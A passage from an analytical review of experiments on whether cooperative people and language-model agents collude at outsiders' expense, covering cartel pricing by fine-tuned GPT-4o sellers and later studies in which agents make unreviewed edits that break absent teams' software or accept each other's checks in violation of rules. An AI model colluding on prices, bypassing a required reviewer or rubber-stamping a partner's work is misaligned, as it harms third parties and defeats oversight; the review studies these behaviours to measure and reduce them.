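After about ten pairings, participants cooperated more when doing so cost the organisation money. In the last eleven pairings, their cooperation rate was 21 percentage points higher after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, gender and field of study. Pairs whose cooperation cost the organisation money also spent a larger share of their rounds in unbroken cooperation.

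Johnsen and Kvaløy explain this with a theory by Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt, in which people care more about a partner who treats them better than they expected. Players expect less cooperation when it harms the public, so they form a stronger bond with a partner who cooperates anyway than they would in a harmless game. Johnsen and Kvaløy see the same kind of bond in the lysine cartel, in which the world's five largest producers of this animal-feed additive doubled its price. On a recording, a member called competitors "our friends" and customers "the enemy".

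If this is right, concern for the partner and concern for outsiders can diverge over time, even in people who began with both. A single-round test would then be falsely reassuring. The group of students that cooperated least when they first played the harmful game ended up cooperating most.

However, the evidence for the reversal is weaker than that for the initial caution. Before the adjustments, the difference over all pairings was significant only at the 10% level. The statistics also treat the 120 students as independent, but students in the same session played each other repeatedly and learned from each other's moves. There were only three sessions of each kind, so one unusually cooperative session could account for much of the difference.

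The type of victim also matters. The organisation missed out on a donation of about a third of a euro per defection, while the bystander in Bonn lost money they already had. People may find it easier to stop worrying about a student organisation than about a person in the same room. Buyers in a large market are probably more like the organisation, since each loses a little and never meets the seller.

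Other experiments suggest that people protect outsiders less when they have a relationship with another insider or a strong incentive to do harm. Zhurakhovska describes a repeated game by Engel and Bettina Rockenbach in which four insiders could pay into a common fund. They paid no less when their contributions harmed three passive outsiders, and seemed to want a bigger lead over the outsiders. In a bribery game by Klaus Abbink, reciprocity between the briber and the official outweighed fairness towards the workers it harmed. In one-round coordination games that Johnsen and Kvaløy cite, James Bland and Nikos Nikiforakis found that people would pay to avoid doing large harm to a third party, but ignored the harm when their own incentives favored the harmful choice strongly enough.

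### Helping one's group without hurting the other

People who cooperate may want to harm a bystander, or may only accept the harm. Psychologists use games between groups to separate these motives. In Gary Bornstein's intergroup prisoner's dilemma, members of two groups privately decide whether to pay into their own group's pool. Contributing costs a member more than they get back, but it benefits their group as a whole and takes money from the other group. People do contribute, but their motive could be loyalty to their own group or hostility to the other.

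Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *In-Group Love and Out-Group Hate as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, added a harmless pool alongside the harmful one. Suppose each group has three members, and a token is worth 2 units to a member who keeps it. A token in either pool pays 1 unit to each member of the contributor's group, so the contributor ends up 1 unit worse off and the group as a whole 1 unit better off. The only difference is that a token in the harmful pool also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

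Given this choice, people contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. Letting group members talk beforehand increased what they gave to their own side, but not what they spent on harming the other. Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues similarly find little evidence for either claim of the wider theory of "parochial altruism": that people have an inborn, unconditional motive to harm other groups, and that this motive is closely tied to helping their own.

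This is evidence against a strong version of the warning about cooperative agents, in which cooperators are hostile to everyone else, but it is much weaker evidence against the ordinary version. Two sellers can fix prices without disliking their customers. They only have to accept that customers will lose money so that they can make more profit, and a cartel has no harmless way to make the same money. Bornstein's original game had no such option either, and people did contribute.

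Aggression is also more common when there is something to take. In a 2016 experiment by De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (*In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict*), members of one three-person group could spend their money on attacking another group, whose members could spend theirs on defence. All money spent this way was lost, but if the attackers outspent the defenders, they took whatever the defenders had left. Defence was stronger and better coordinated than attack, but attackers still won roughly 30% of the contests. When group members could punish one another, spending on attack rose more than spending on defence, but the attackers did not win more often.

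How people treat outsiders can also depend on who the outsiders are. In *Individuals prefer to harm their own group*, Gershon and Fridman found that people in group conflicts would rather harm their own side than help the opposing one. A cartel's customers are not usually a rival group, but agents that came to see buyers as opponents, as the lysine producers did, might be reluctant to make concessions to them even when refusing hurt the agents themselves.

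### Prosocial people and individualists

Most of these results are averages, but prediction depends more on whether the people who are kind to partners also spare outsiders. Researchers usually sort people by *social value orientation*, which they measure by having each person divide money with a stranger several times. Prosocial people choose equal splits or large joint payoffs, while individualists take as much as they can for themselves.

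In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018), people chose between helping only their own group and helping both groups. Helping only their own group harmed the other group in some versions and left it unaffected in others. Across three experiments, prosocial people favoured their own group as long as this did not harm the other, while individualists favoured their own group either way.

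This is the most direct support for the hopeful view. Both kinds of people could look equally loyal when their loyalty harmed nobody, but they behaved differently once it harmed someone. This also fits the Düsseldorf experiment, where the scale that was associated with more harmful cooperation included individualism.

De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden (2015) found in *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals* that prosocial people gave up more for their group in a conflict than selfish people did. Parochial altruism appeared especially among people who were already occupied with another task. So prosocial people can be more useful to their side in a conflict than selfish people, and caring about the other side may take attention that distracted people don't have.

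The two findings are compatible. Aaldering and colleagues let participants be generous to everyone, and prosocial people did so. In a conflict where loyalty requires personal sacrifice, selfish people contribute little to anything, including the fight. Whether prosocial people do more or less damage than selfish ones therefore depends on the options available. Selfishness can protect outsiders when harming them requires a personal sacrifice, but not when harming them is profitable, as in a stable cartel.

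People generally have a moderate preference for their own group. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled experiments and found that people cooperated more with members of their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation. That figure measures whom people help, not whether they would accept harm to someone else.

### Partners who lie together

Some forms of collusion are more like rule-breaking than a contest between groups. In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), one player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros; otherwise neither earned anything. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the pairs in the study reported a match about 82% of the time.

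People who made and reported both rolls alone claimed a match in about 55% of rounds, so people lied more when they had a partner who shared the profit. When a lie would have benefited only the other player, the rate was about 42%. The players didn't need a secret agreement, because a first player who reported a suspicious number of sixes made it easy for the second to join in. Either player could have stopped the fraud by telling the truth.

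The money came from the researchers' budget, and people may not think of taking it as harming anyone. *Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 123 results from nearly 11,000 participants, found that pairs and groups lied more when no third party suffered for it. They also lied more when their partners did, and more as a task went on. Concern for outsiders thus restrains joint dishonesty on average, but partners still grow more dishonest together over time, much as collusion grew among the students in Stavanger.

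Shared decisions may also weaken guilt, which seemed to protect outsiders in one-round games. People who behave badly with an active partner tend to feel less guilty and to find the behavior more acceptable. The way partners combine their decisions matters too. Zhurakhovska cites an experiment by Matthew Ellman and Paul Pezanis-Christou with two-person firms whose production affected a passive third person. Firms that averaged their members' choices were less likely to do harm than firms that required consensus or had a boss.

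### What a person's cooperation rate can predict

Proneness to guilt and a prosocial orientation are therefore the best individual predictors of harm to outsiders, and both are associated with less of it. The effects are moderate and uneven. Guilt made a 30-point difference between two groups of women in Düsseldorf but no clear difference among men, and the player's expectations about the partner mattered more than guilt.

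There is much less evidence that cooperation in an ordinary dilemma predicts willingness to harm outsiders. In the Bonn, Düsseldorf and Stavanger experiments, different people played the harmless and harmful versions, so the results show how harm changes average cooperation, but not whether the people who cooperate most in a harmless game also keep cooperating when it hurts someone. The large drop in cooperation in Bonn shows that many ordinary cooperators care about bystanders, but we can't tell from a person's cooperation rate whether they are one of them.

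Conditional cooperation may not be a stable characteristic. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found that people return a partner's cooperation more often when defecting would gain them little and when it would cost the partner a lot. From people's choices in 64 different dilemmas, they estimated that most put significantly positive weight on others' payoffs. They conclude that conditional cooperation results from this underlying weight and the incentives of the particular game. This supports the proposal to measure such weights directly. Researchers would need to measure them separately for the partner and the outsider, since people evidently can weight the two differently.

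There are several reasons to doubt that these results carry over to AI agents. One is that the players in one-round games knew exactly what the outsider would lose, whereas Fish and colleagues told their language-model sellers nothing about the buyers' losses. Even if these sellers have something that works like guilt, it can hardly restrain them if they never consider the harm.

People in these experiments also kept the money they earned, so they gave up their own money when they spared the outsider. An AI agent usually earns money for a principal, the person or firm it acts for, so the principal loses money if the agent refuses to collude. A considerate agent may therefore put its principal first, as a considerate employee might. Individualism, which was associated with harmful cooperation in Düsseldorf, has no obvious counterpart in an agent that keeps none of the money it earns.

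These measures might not predict what a language model does. A model is trained on a great deal of text about guilt, so it can fill in a questionnaire as a conscientious person would without its answers predicting the prices it later sets. Even in people, the answers are only modestly linked to choices, and researchers would have to establish separately that the link exists in models.

Finally, AI agents often deal with copies of themselves. In both Bonn and Düsseldorf, people who expected their partner to cooperate were far more likely to cooperate at the bystander's expense. Two copies of one model have unusually good reason to expect the same move from each other. If expectations affect models as they affect people, two copies might keep cooperating at a level of harm to the bystander at which two strangers in a laboratory would stop.

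## Language models scored in dilemmas and then placed in markets

To learn how a language model that scores well on cooperation will behave as a seller, researchers have to score it in a dilemma and then put the same model in a market, because experiments with people can't show this. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* reports the most direct test of this kind, in which researchers trained copies of one model to play the prisoner's dilemma selfishly or morally and then had the copies compete on price. The original model cooperated most and charged the highest prices, but the moral version cooperated almost as often and charged the lowest.

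### A selfish and a moral version of GPT-4o

The researchers used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. A strategy specifies what to do when moving first, how to reply to cooperation, and how to reply to defection.

They made each agent by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on 400 dilemmas with different payoffs and a worked solution to each. The selfish agent's solutions maximised its own expected payoff, and the moral agent's followed the homo moralis formula with κ = 1/2.

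In one of the selfish agent's examples, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. When the agent moves second and its partner has cooperated, it should defect to get 90 instead of 81. When it moves first, its best move depends on how it expects the partner to respond. The examples assume that 28% of partners cooperate after cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection, roughly as people do. Cooperating then yields an average of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2, and defecting yields 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7, so even a selfish player should cooperate when moving first.

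The researchers then tested each agent on six sets of payoffs, with 50 sessions for each set. They took the figures for people from an earlier experiment with the same payoffs.

| Player | Cooperates when moving first | Returns cooperation | Cooperates after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish agent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral agent | 98% | 89% | 6% |
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |

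Only the replies to cooperation distinguish the selfish agent from the other two. Judged by first moves alone, it would be the most cooperative of the three. Its cooperative first moves often made no sense given the replies it predicted, and the researchers suspect it had been given too many examples in which cooperating first was the right answer.

Payoffs had little effect on the untuned model, which returned its partner's cooperation at least 90% of the time in every set. It almost never cooperated after a defection. But when the prompt used the instructions written for the human participants, it cooperated after 95% of defections.

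The moral agent was more selective. It always returned cooperation in five of the six sets, but did so only 32% of the time in the sixth. In that game, each player got 45 points if both cooperated, while a lone defector got 90 and the other player got 10. The pair's total was therefore higher when one player exploited the other (100) than when both cooperated (90), so cooperation by everyone is not the best rule there.

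### The same agents as sellers

Next, two copies of each agent acted as the two sellers in the drinks market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The researchers gave them a profit-focused prompt and a competitive one, adapted from Fish and colleagues' profit and undercutting prompts. Each condition had three runs of 300 rounds, and the prices below are averages over the last 20 rounds.

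| Agent | Returns cooperation | Price, profit-focused prompt | Price, competitive prompt | Buyers' loss, profit-focused prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 98% | 1.838 | 1.528 | 322 |
| Selfish agent | 0% | 1.726 | 1.475 | 229 |
| Moral agent | 89% | 1.639 | 1.436 | 153 |

The last column, calculated from the demand formula, gives the surplus that 1,000 potential buyers would lose if both sellers charged the average price shown instead of the competitive price.

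Price does not rise steadily with cooperation. As the rate of returned cooperation goes from 0% to 89% to 98%, the price with the profit-focused prompt falls from 1.726 to 1.639 and then rises to 1.838. The lowest and highest prices both occur at high rates of returned cooperation, so a buyer who knew only that a seller returned cooperation about nine times in ten could not predict which price to expect.

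The selfish and moral agents give the cleanest comparison because their training differed only in what counted as a good answer. The moral agent charged 0.087 less than the selfish one with the profit-focused prompt and 0.039 less with the competitive prompt. This supports the view that prosocial agents spare outsiders, and it is the only evidence here from an experiment that changed an agent's disposition by training. It also counts against the view that cooperation and collusion are one behavior. The selfish agent's behavior counts against that view too, because it never returned a partner's cooperation yet set prices more than halfway to the monopoly level.

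The untuned model's results are harder to interpret. It cooperated at least as much as the moral agent but cost buyers about twice as much. Perhaps a general readiness to go along with a partner leads to collusion, while a more principled kind of cooperation does not. But both trained agents charged less than the untuned one, so training on 400 payoff calculations might lower a model's prices whatever preference they teach. A control agent trained on similar calculations with no preference built in would have tested this.

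The prompt also affected prices at least as much as the training did. Switching from the competitive to the profit-focused prompt raised prices by 0.20 to 0.31, depending on the agent, while the largest price gap between agents with the same prompt was 0.20. We would expect this result if collusion does not require a cooperative disposition.

### Why the moral agent was cheap

The moral agent charged 1.639 and 1.436, both lower than its own formula implies. A homo moralis seller with κ = 1/2 should charge about 1.71 if it imagines only its rival copying its price.

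Incomplete training explains some of the difference. The agent's choices in the games gave an estimated κ of 0.41, below the target of 0.5. With κ at 0.41, the formula predicts a price of 1.66, close to the 1.639 the agent charged with the profit-focused prompt. But the formula also predicts that a selfish seller will charge 1.47, less than a moral one, and the selfish agent charged more than the moral one with both prompts.

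The researchers describe the moral agent's price of 1.436, which is below the competitive price, as consistent with Kantian preferences. It is also almost exactly the 1.44 that the formula gives when the seller imagines being a buyer too. This match is probably a coincidence, because the training games had no buyers and the formula doesn't explain why changing the prompt would move the price by 0.20.

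The paper also estimates each agent's aversion to being ahead of its partner. Each point of lead counted as a loss of 0.61 points for the untuned model, 0.44 for the moral agent, 0.22 for the selfish agent and 0.24 for people. In the drinks market, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price optimally gains about 74 a round and gets about 212 ahead of its rival. For the untuned model, that lead would count as a loss of 129, more than the 74 it gains, so it would keep the monopoly price even in a single round.

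This could explain the untuned model's high prices, but it wrongly predicts the moral agent's. The same lead would cost the moral agent 94, still more than 74, and its κ gives it a further reason not to undercut. Only the selfish agent, for which the lead would cost 47, should be tempted to undercut. A forecast based on preferences estimated from the dilemmas and similar games would therefore have been that the selfish agent would set the lowest prices. The researchers caution that these estimates summarise behavior and may not be the model's real preferences, and the failed forecast supports that caution.

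A simpler explanation is that the moral agent is rigid. It tended to settle on a price, and it changed its price less within a run than the other two agents did. When the researchers paired it with the selfish agent and gave both the profit-focused prompt, the moral agent charged 1.683 and the selfish agent 1.656, and the selfish agent earned more. If the moral agent mostly keeps the price it reaches early, its average price depends heavily on a few early rounds.

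Three runs are too few to rule this out. The averages cover 60 rounds per condition, but rounds within a run are not independent, so each average is based on only three independent markets. The three agents did rank in the same order with both prompts, but this would happen one time in six if the order were random. If average prices vary between markets with a standard deviation of 0.1, a researcher would need about 21 markets per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.087 gap between the selfish and moral agents.

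The study also covers only one market and one old model. Without any fine-tuning, OpenAI's later reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini cooperated close to 0% of the time in the same dilemmas, but the researchers did not test them as sellers.

### Scores for many models

Comparing many models not trained for the purpose would avoid some of these problems. This requires a cooperation score and a collusion measure for each model, but the largest cooperation study provides only the cooperation scores. In that study, Affonso had 25 models play 38 games, none of which is a market where sellers set prices. The closest games are three auctions, and the study does not measure whether bidders colluded in them.

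The scores are also less comparable than they look. Each is an average over ten games, including four prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games, and a game with a shared resource that collapses if players take too much. The 16 mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing. The nine frontier models played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial each.

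How often a reciprocating agent cooperates depends heavily on its partners. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.5% and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.8%. In rounds after the first, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%, but Opus's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time and Haiku's only 50%. If Opus had responded to its partners in the same way but met cooperation only as often as Haiku did, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time. More than half of the gap therefore reflects what their partners did. Opus caused some of that difference itself, because a tit-for-tat partner returns cooperation, but how much can't be determined from the score.

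*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more uniform design. It tested six set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each model played every other in four dilemmas and was told to maximise its own points. In single-round games, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, though it contributed just 20% of the time in the public goods game.

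Affonso also tested two of these models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%. Both defected almost every time in the other study. The obvious reason for the difference is that Affonso's games had ten rounds instead of one.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested ways to make cooperation worthwhile. The table gives the models' average payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

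| Addition to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Later rounds with new partners, who see the player's record | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Later rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that moves for players who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

Models that defected in a single round kept to the cooperative outcome after drafting contracts and voting on them. They mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoffs.

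These findings weaken the case for treating a low one-round score as protection against cartels. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator or a contract, like repetition with patient players, can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than an equilibrium of the original game does. In the drinks market, the monopoly price is such an outcome if sellers choose from a finite list of prices, because the buyers aren't players. The researchers name collusion as a risk of their work and advise caution in using it.

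### Too few matching models

Several studies do measure how collusive particular models are. The table sets their results beside the nearest cooperation score.

| Model | Result as a seller | Nearest cooperation score | Same version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collusion index 0.79 (Lee) | 39.8% (Affonso) | Yes |
| GPT-5 nano | Collusion index −0.15 (Lee) | 1.5% (Affonso) | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Collusion index 0.72 (Lee) | 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash (Affonso) | No |
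| DeepSeek Flash | Collusion index 0.24 (Lee) | 31.0% for DeepSeek V3 (Affonso) | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Collusion index 0.43 (Fish and colleagues) | Near 0% in one round (Tewolde and colleagues) | Yes |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Average price 1.838 | About 50% in one round for the May 2024 version (Tewolde and colleagues) | No |
| GPT-4.1 | Divided up products with its rival (Lin and colleagues) | 53.7% (Affonso) | Yes |
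| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formed a cartel in Vending-Bench (Futurism) | 71.5% (Affonso) | Yes |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano can be compared on both cooperation and collusion, with the same kind of measure for each. The more cooperative of the two colluded more, but two models are too few for a meaningful correlation, since any two points lie on a line. Haiku was the most collusive model in Lee's markets but ranked only 11th for cooperation among Affonso's 25 models.

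Cooperation rates vary too much between neighbouring versions of a model to use one version's score in place of another's. In Affonso's study, the rate rose from 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 nano. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could look like a poor cooperator or a good one, depending on which related model's score was used.

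GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o are the most interesting pair to compare because both sold in the same market with a similar profit-focused prompt. GPT-5.2 hardly ever cooperated in one-round dilemmas and GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but their average prices were similar, at 1.79 and 1.838. The versions of GPT-4o don't match and the two experiments differed in other ways, so this only weakly suggests that the one-round score is a poor predictor of prices.

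Agrawal and colleagues, who ran double auctions in 2025, also found that models varied in their propensity to collude. But ranking the models by their asking prices might produce a different order from ranking them by their gains, so researchers would have to choose one ranking before comparing it with a cooperation score.

### What an unstable score does to a correlation

Matching the versions would not be enough if a model's score changed with details that should not matter. Han and colleagues' rescaling of payoffs shows how large such changes can be. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across their ten payoff scales, each based on 200 games.

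| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok has both the lowest and the highest cooperation rate of the five models, so it is the least cooperative at one scale and the most cooperative at another. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varies much less, and its range includes the 39.8% that Affonso found with a different prompt.

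How researchers change the stakes may also matter. In the fine-tuning study, GPT-4o's cooperation hardly changed when a point was worth $5,000 instead of 50 cents. The points in that study's prompt stayed the same and only their dollar value changed, whereas Han and colleagues changed the payoff numbers themselves. Models might be reacting to how the numbers look, such as 0.02 instead of 20, but Han and colleagues' design can't separate this from a reaction to the size of the payoffs.

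Random instability pulls a correlation towards zero. Call a measure's *reliability* the share of the variation between models that would persist if a researcher measured them again with a different but equally good prompt. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability of the score}\times\text{reliability of the collusion measure}}$$

If the true correlation between cooperativeness and collusion is 0.8 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is only 0.4. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.4 barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a study would need about 47 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With only four models, as in Lee's markets, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant. A weak correlation could therefore mean that cooperativeness has little to do with collusion, or that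 researchers measured one of them badly.

Models from the same developer also resemble one another, which reduces the effective sample size. The four frontier Claude models that Affonso tested all scored between 69.0% and 71.5%, so in a correlation they would count for little more than one model.

Some error can strengthen a correlation. Han and colleagues found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. If such a model starts by cooperating, it will get a high cooperation score. If it also starts with a high price, as the Claude and Gemini sellers did in Lee's markets, it will get a high collusion index. This inertia would make cooperation and collusion correlate even if the model gave no weight to its partner's interests and had no skill at reciprocating.

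Instability also makes it hard to change a model's cooperativeness with a prompt. In Han and colleagues' games, Qwen3 and Grok cooperated less when the prompt called them cooperative than when it called them selfish, at both small and large payoff scales. For Qwen3, the difference was 68 percentage points at the larger scales. GPT-4o hardly followed such labels either. In the fine-tuning study, it still returned cooperation every time when it was only prompted, not fine-tuned, to be purely self-interested. Experimenters who tell one seller to be cooperative and another to be selfish therefore need to check in a dilemma that the instructions worked before drawing conclusions from the sellers' prices.

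### A test with matched models

To settle the question, researchers would need to score the same current models in both dilemmas and markets. Each model should play repeated dilemmas against the same set of partners, with several payoff scales and wordings. They could then split the prompts in half and check whether the models rank similarly on both halves. If they don't, there is no point in testing the models in markets.

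In the market, each model would need at least the 20 runs per condition that Lee used, and more if prices varied widely. The researchers should report profits and buyers' losses as well as prices, because prices above the monopoly level hurt buyers but make the sellers look less collusive. They should also compare models from the same developer, so that a difference between two companies' training methods is not mistaken for an effect of cooperativeness.

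There may never be 47 sufficiently different models to compare, but a researcher can fine-tune one current model into as many agents as they are willing to train. Training agents with κ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, plus a control trained on neutral calculations, would show whether prices rise or fall as cooperation increases. The homo moralis formula predicts that prices will rise if the agents consider only their rival, and fall if they also consider the buyers.

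## Helpful agents and absent parties in shared work

AI agents that help each other can harm outsiders even when no profit is at stake. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate programming tasks and no shared reward. One agent often did the other a favour that nobody reviewed, and with three of the four models these favours frequently broke an absent team's software. The fourth model, Claude, helped more often than the others on a benchmark without outsiders, yet almost never harmed the absent team. How readily a model helped its partner therefore did not indicate whether it would harm others.

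### How a favour does damage

In each run, one agent needs changes to files that the other agent owns. The rules require it to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that harm nobody. After two warm-up tasks the reviewer stops answering, but the owner can still edit its own files. Choudhury and colleagues count an unreviewed edit as a favour if it goes beyond the owner's task and helps with the other agent's task.

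The owner gains nothing by this. Each agent earns points only when its own work passes hidden tests, and the two never swap roles during a run, which rules out reciprocity and future gain as motives. The favours therefore aren't collusion under the payoff definition, which requires every insider to gain.

The outsiders are teams whose services use the same files but who have no agent in the conversation. In one task, a service needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but the shared limit is 100. The owner can raise the limit for everyone, which breaks another team's service, or add a separate limit for the service that needs it, which harms no one. Half of the ten tasks after the warm-up are traps of this kind, in which the obvious change does harm and a more careful one does not. In the other half, no absent team depends on the setting.

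Agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs on this benchmark, called FavorBench, and in 95% of runs on CooperBench, which uses real open-source projects. To detect harm, the researchers undid each favour and checked whether the absent team's failing tests then passed. By this measure, 43.7% of the completed favours on trap tasks did harm, although the researchers had confirmed that every trap had a safe alternative.

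| Model | Tasks with a favour, CooperBench | Tasks with a favour, FavorBench | Trap favours that did harm | The same, after seeing rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 89.0% | 29.0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.5% | 43.2% | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 56.0% | 70.2% | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 46.5% | 60.4% | 70.3% | 52.3% |

The last column comes from a second set of runs, in which the warm-up tasks were traps and the reviewer rejected harmful requests.

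CooperBench has no absent team, so it resembles an ordinary cooperation test. Claude and Gemini scored almost the same on it, but on the traps three quarters of Gemini's favours did harm and none of Claude's did. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but this pair shows that models with similar scores in a harmless setting can differ widely in how often their favours do harm.

The FavorBench scores predict harm no better. Among the three models that did harm, GPT helped most often and Gemini least often, but GPT's favours were the least likely to do damage and Gemini's the most likely, so the two differences roughly cancel out. If favours were as common on traps as on other tasks, GPT's would have harmed an absent team on about 35% of traps (0.702 × 0.497), Gemini's on 32% and DeepSeek's on 42%.

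Claude did far fewer favours on FavorBench than on CooperBench, but the difference may not reflect concern for outsiders. Half of the FavorBench tasks put no outsider at risk, and on CooperBench the owner could help by approving a change that the other agent had already written. Claude also rarely refused explicitly, with a rate below 4%, as for every other model. On 36% of FavorBench tasks, it endorsed the change but didn't make it.

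Agents often helped without being asked. DeepSeek agents asked the owner directly on only 6.6% of tasks, and owners volunteered 89% of the favours. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT agents to send requests only to the reviewer. The direct requests stopped, but owners who saw the messages to the reviewer still did favours on 61% of tasks, compared with 86% without the instruction. The harmful share of favours stayed at about 44%.

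Not every model is this helpful. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten copies of a model exchange information they needed for their tasks. Sharing carried no penalty, and the instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. When a program sent all the requests, so that agents mainly had to answer them, groups of OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini completed less than 20% of the tasks they could have completed with perfect cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 91% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. Those are 2025 models, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna did the most favours on FavorBench, so helpfulness can apparently vary a great deal between one developer's models. A model that withholds help that carries no penalty would also do few favours that harm outsiders, but not out of concern for them.

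### Indifference, ignorance and pressure to finish

An owner that breaks another team's service may not care about that team, may not know about the harm, or may be so focused on finishing the blocked task that it takes the quickest route. Each explanation calls for a different remedy and a different prediction about how the same agent would treat a cartel's customers.

The main experiment can't distinguish owners that didn't care about the absent team from owners that cared but didn't notice the danger, because both would make the same edit. The experiment hid the harm, since the tests that agents could run still passed after a harmful change, and afterwards each agent saw only its own results.

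Claude's results show that an agent could avoid the harm without being told about it. All the agents could read the repository, including the absent teams' code. But Claude may have a habit of making the narrowest change that works, as many careful programmers do. The harmless tasks offer a way to check, because an agent with that habit would make narrow changes there too, whereas an agent that looked for affected teams would make them mainly on the traps.

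Runs in which agents learned about the harm give better evidence on the role of ignorance. With all three models that did damage, a smaller share of favours was harmful after warm-up tasks in which the reviewer had rejected harmful requests. Choudhury and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Luna only trap tasks, 200 in each condition, and told the agents after each task what had happened to the other teams. One type of report listed the failed tests and the shared files that the agents had changed, and a more detailed type also identified the change that caused each failure. In another condition, every agent lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed.

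| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Points penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Report of failures | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Report that traces the cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The more detailed report cut harmful favours by almost half, while the agents lost no points and helped each other more often. Agents indifferent to the harm would have had no reason to change, so ignorance probably explains much of the original harm.

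This doesn't prove that the agents cared, though, because the reports came with an instruction to take failures affecting other teams into account. An indifferent agent that follows instructions would also have become more careful. The penalty condition has a similar problem, since its agents both learned about the harm and lost points for it. It reduced harm about as much as the detailed report did, which suggests that the penalty itself added little. To isolate concern for outsiders, researchers would have to report the failures with no penalty and no instruction.

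About a fifth of favours did harm even with the detailed report. The report covered earlier tasks, and no task appeared twice in a run, so an owner had to work out that a different change might also be dangerous. The remaining harm could come from owners failing to work this out or not bothering to check.

The agents did favours because they were under pressure to finish, not because they preferred to avoid review. In a smaller test where the reviewer stayed available throughout, GPT agents did no favours, compared with favours on 54% of tasks when the reviewer dropped out. The agent that needed the changes also completed 93% of its tasks, up from 54%.

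But pressure on the owner had the opposite effect. When the researchers cut the owner's limit from 15 turns per task to 8, the favour rate fell from 86% to 43%, and at 4 turns it fell to zero. Four turns were enough to help, since owners explicitly told to help did so on 87% of tasks. The harmful share stayed about the same at 8 turns, though it should have risen if haste made owners careless. So a blocked task creates the need for a favour, but time pressure doesn't seem to explain why the owner picks the harmful version.

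### Collusion that outlasts its reward

The owners on FavorBench had no reward for helping. Cahyono studied the reverse case by taking the reward away from pairs of agents that had learned to accept each other's code checks without verifying them. The rules let an agent accept only if it has seen its partner's complete record, but the record is too long to send, so the rules always require rejection. Accepting usually earns more points because the reward depends on whether the partner's work was correct. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept anyway.

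With each of three small models, 15 pairs of agents played until they had colluded twice. Cahyono then saved their memories and restarted each pair from them several times, with a different change each time. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
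| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
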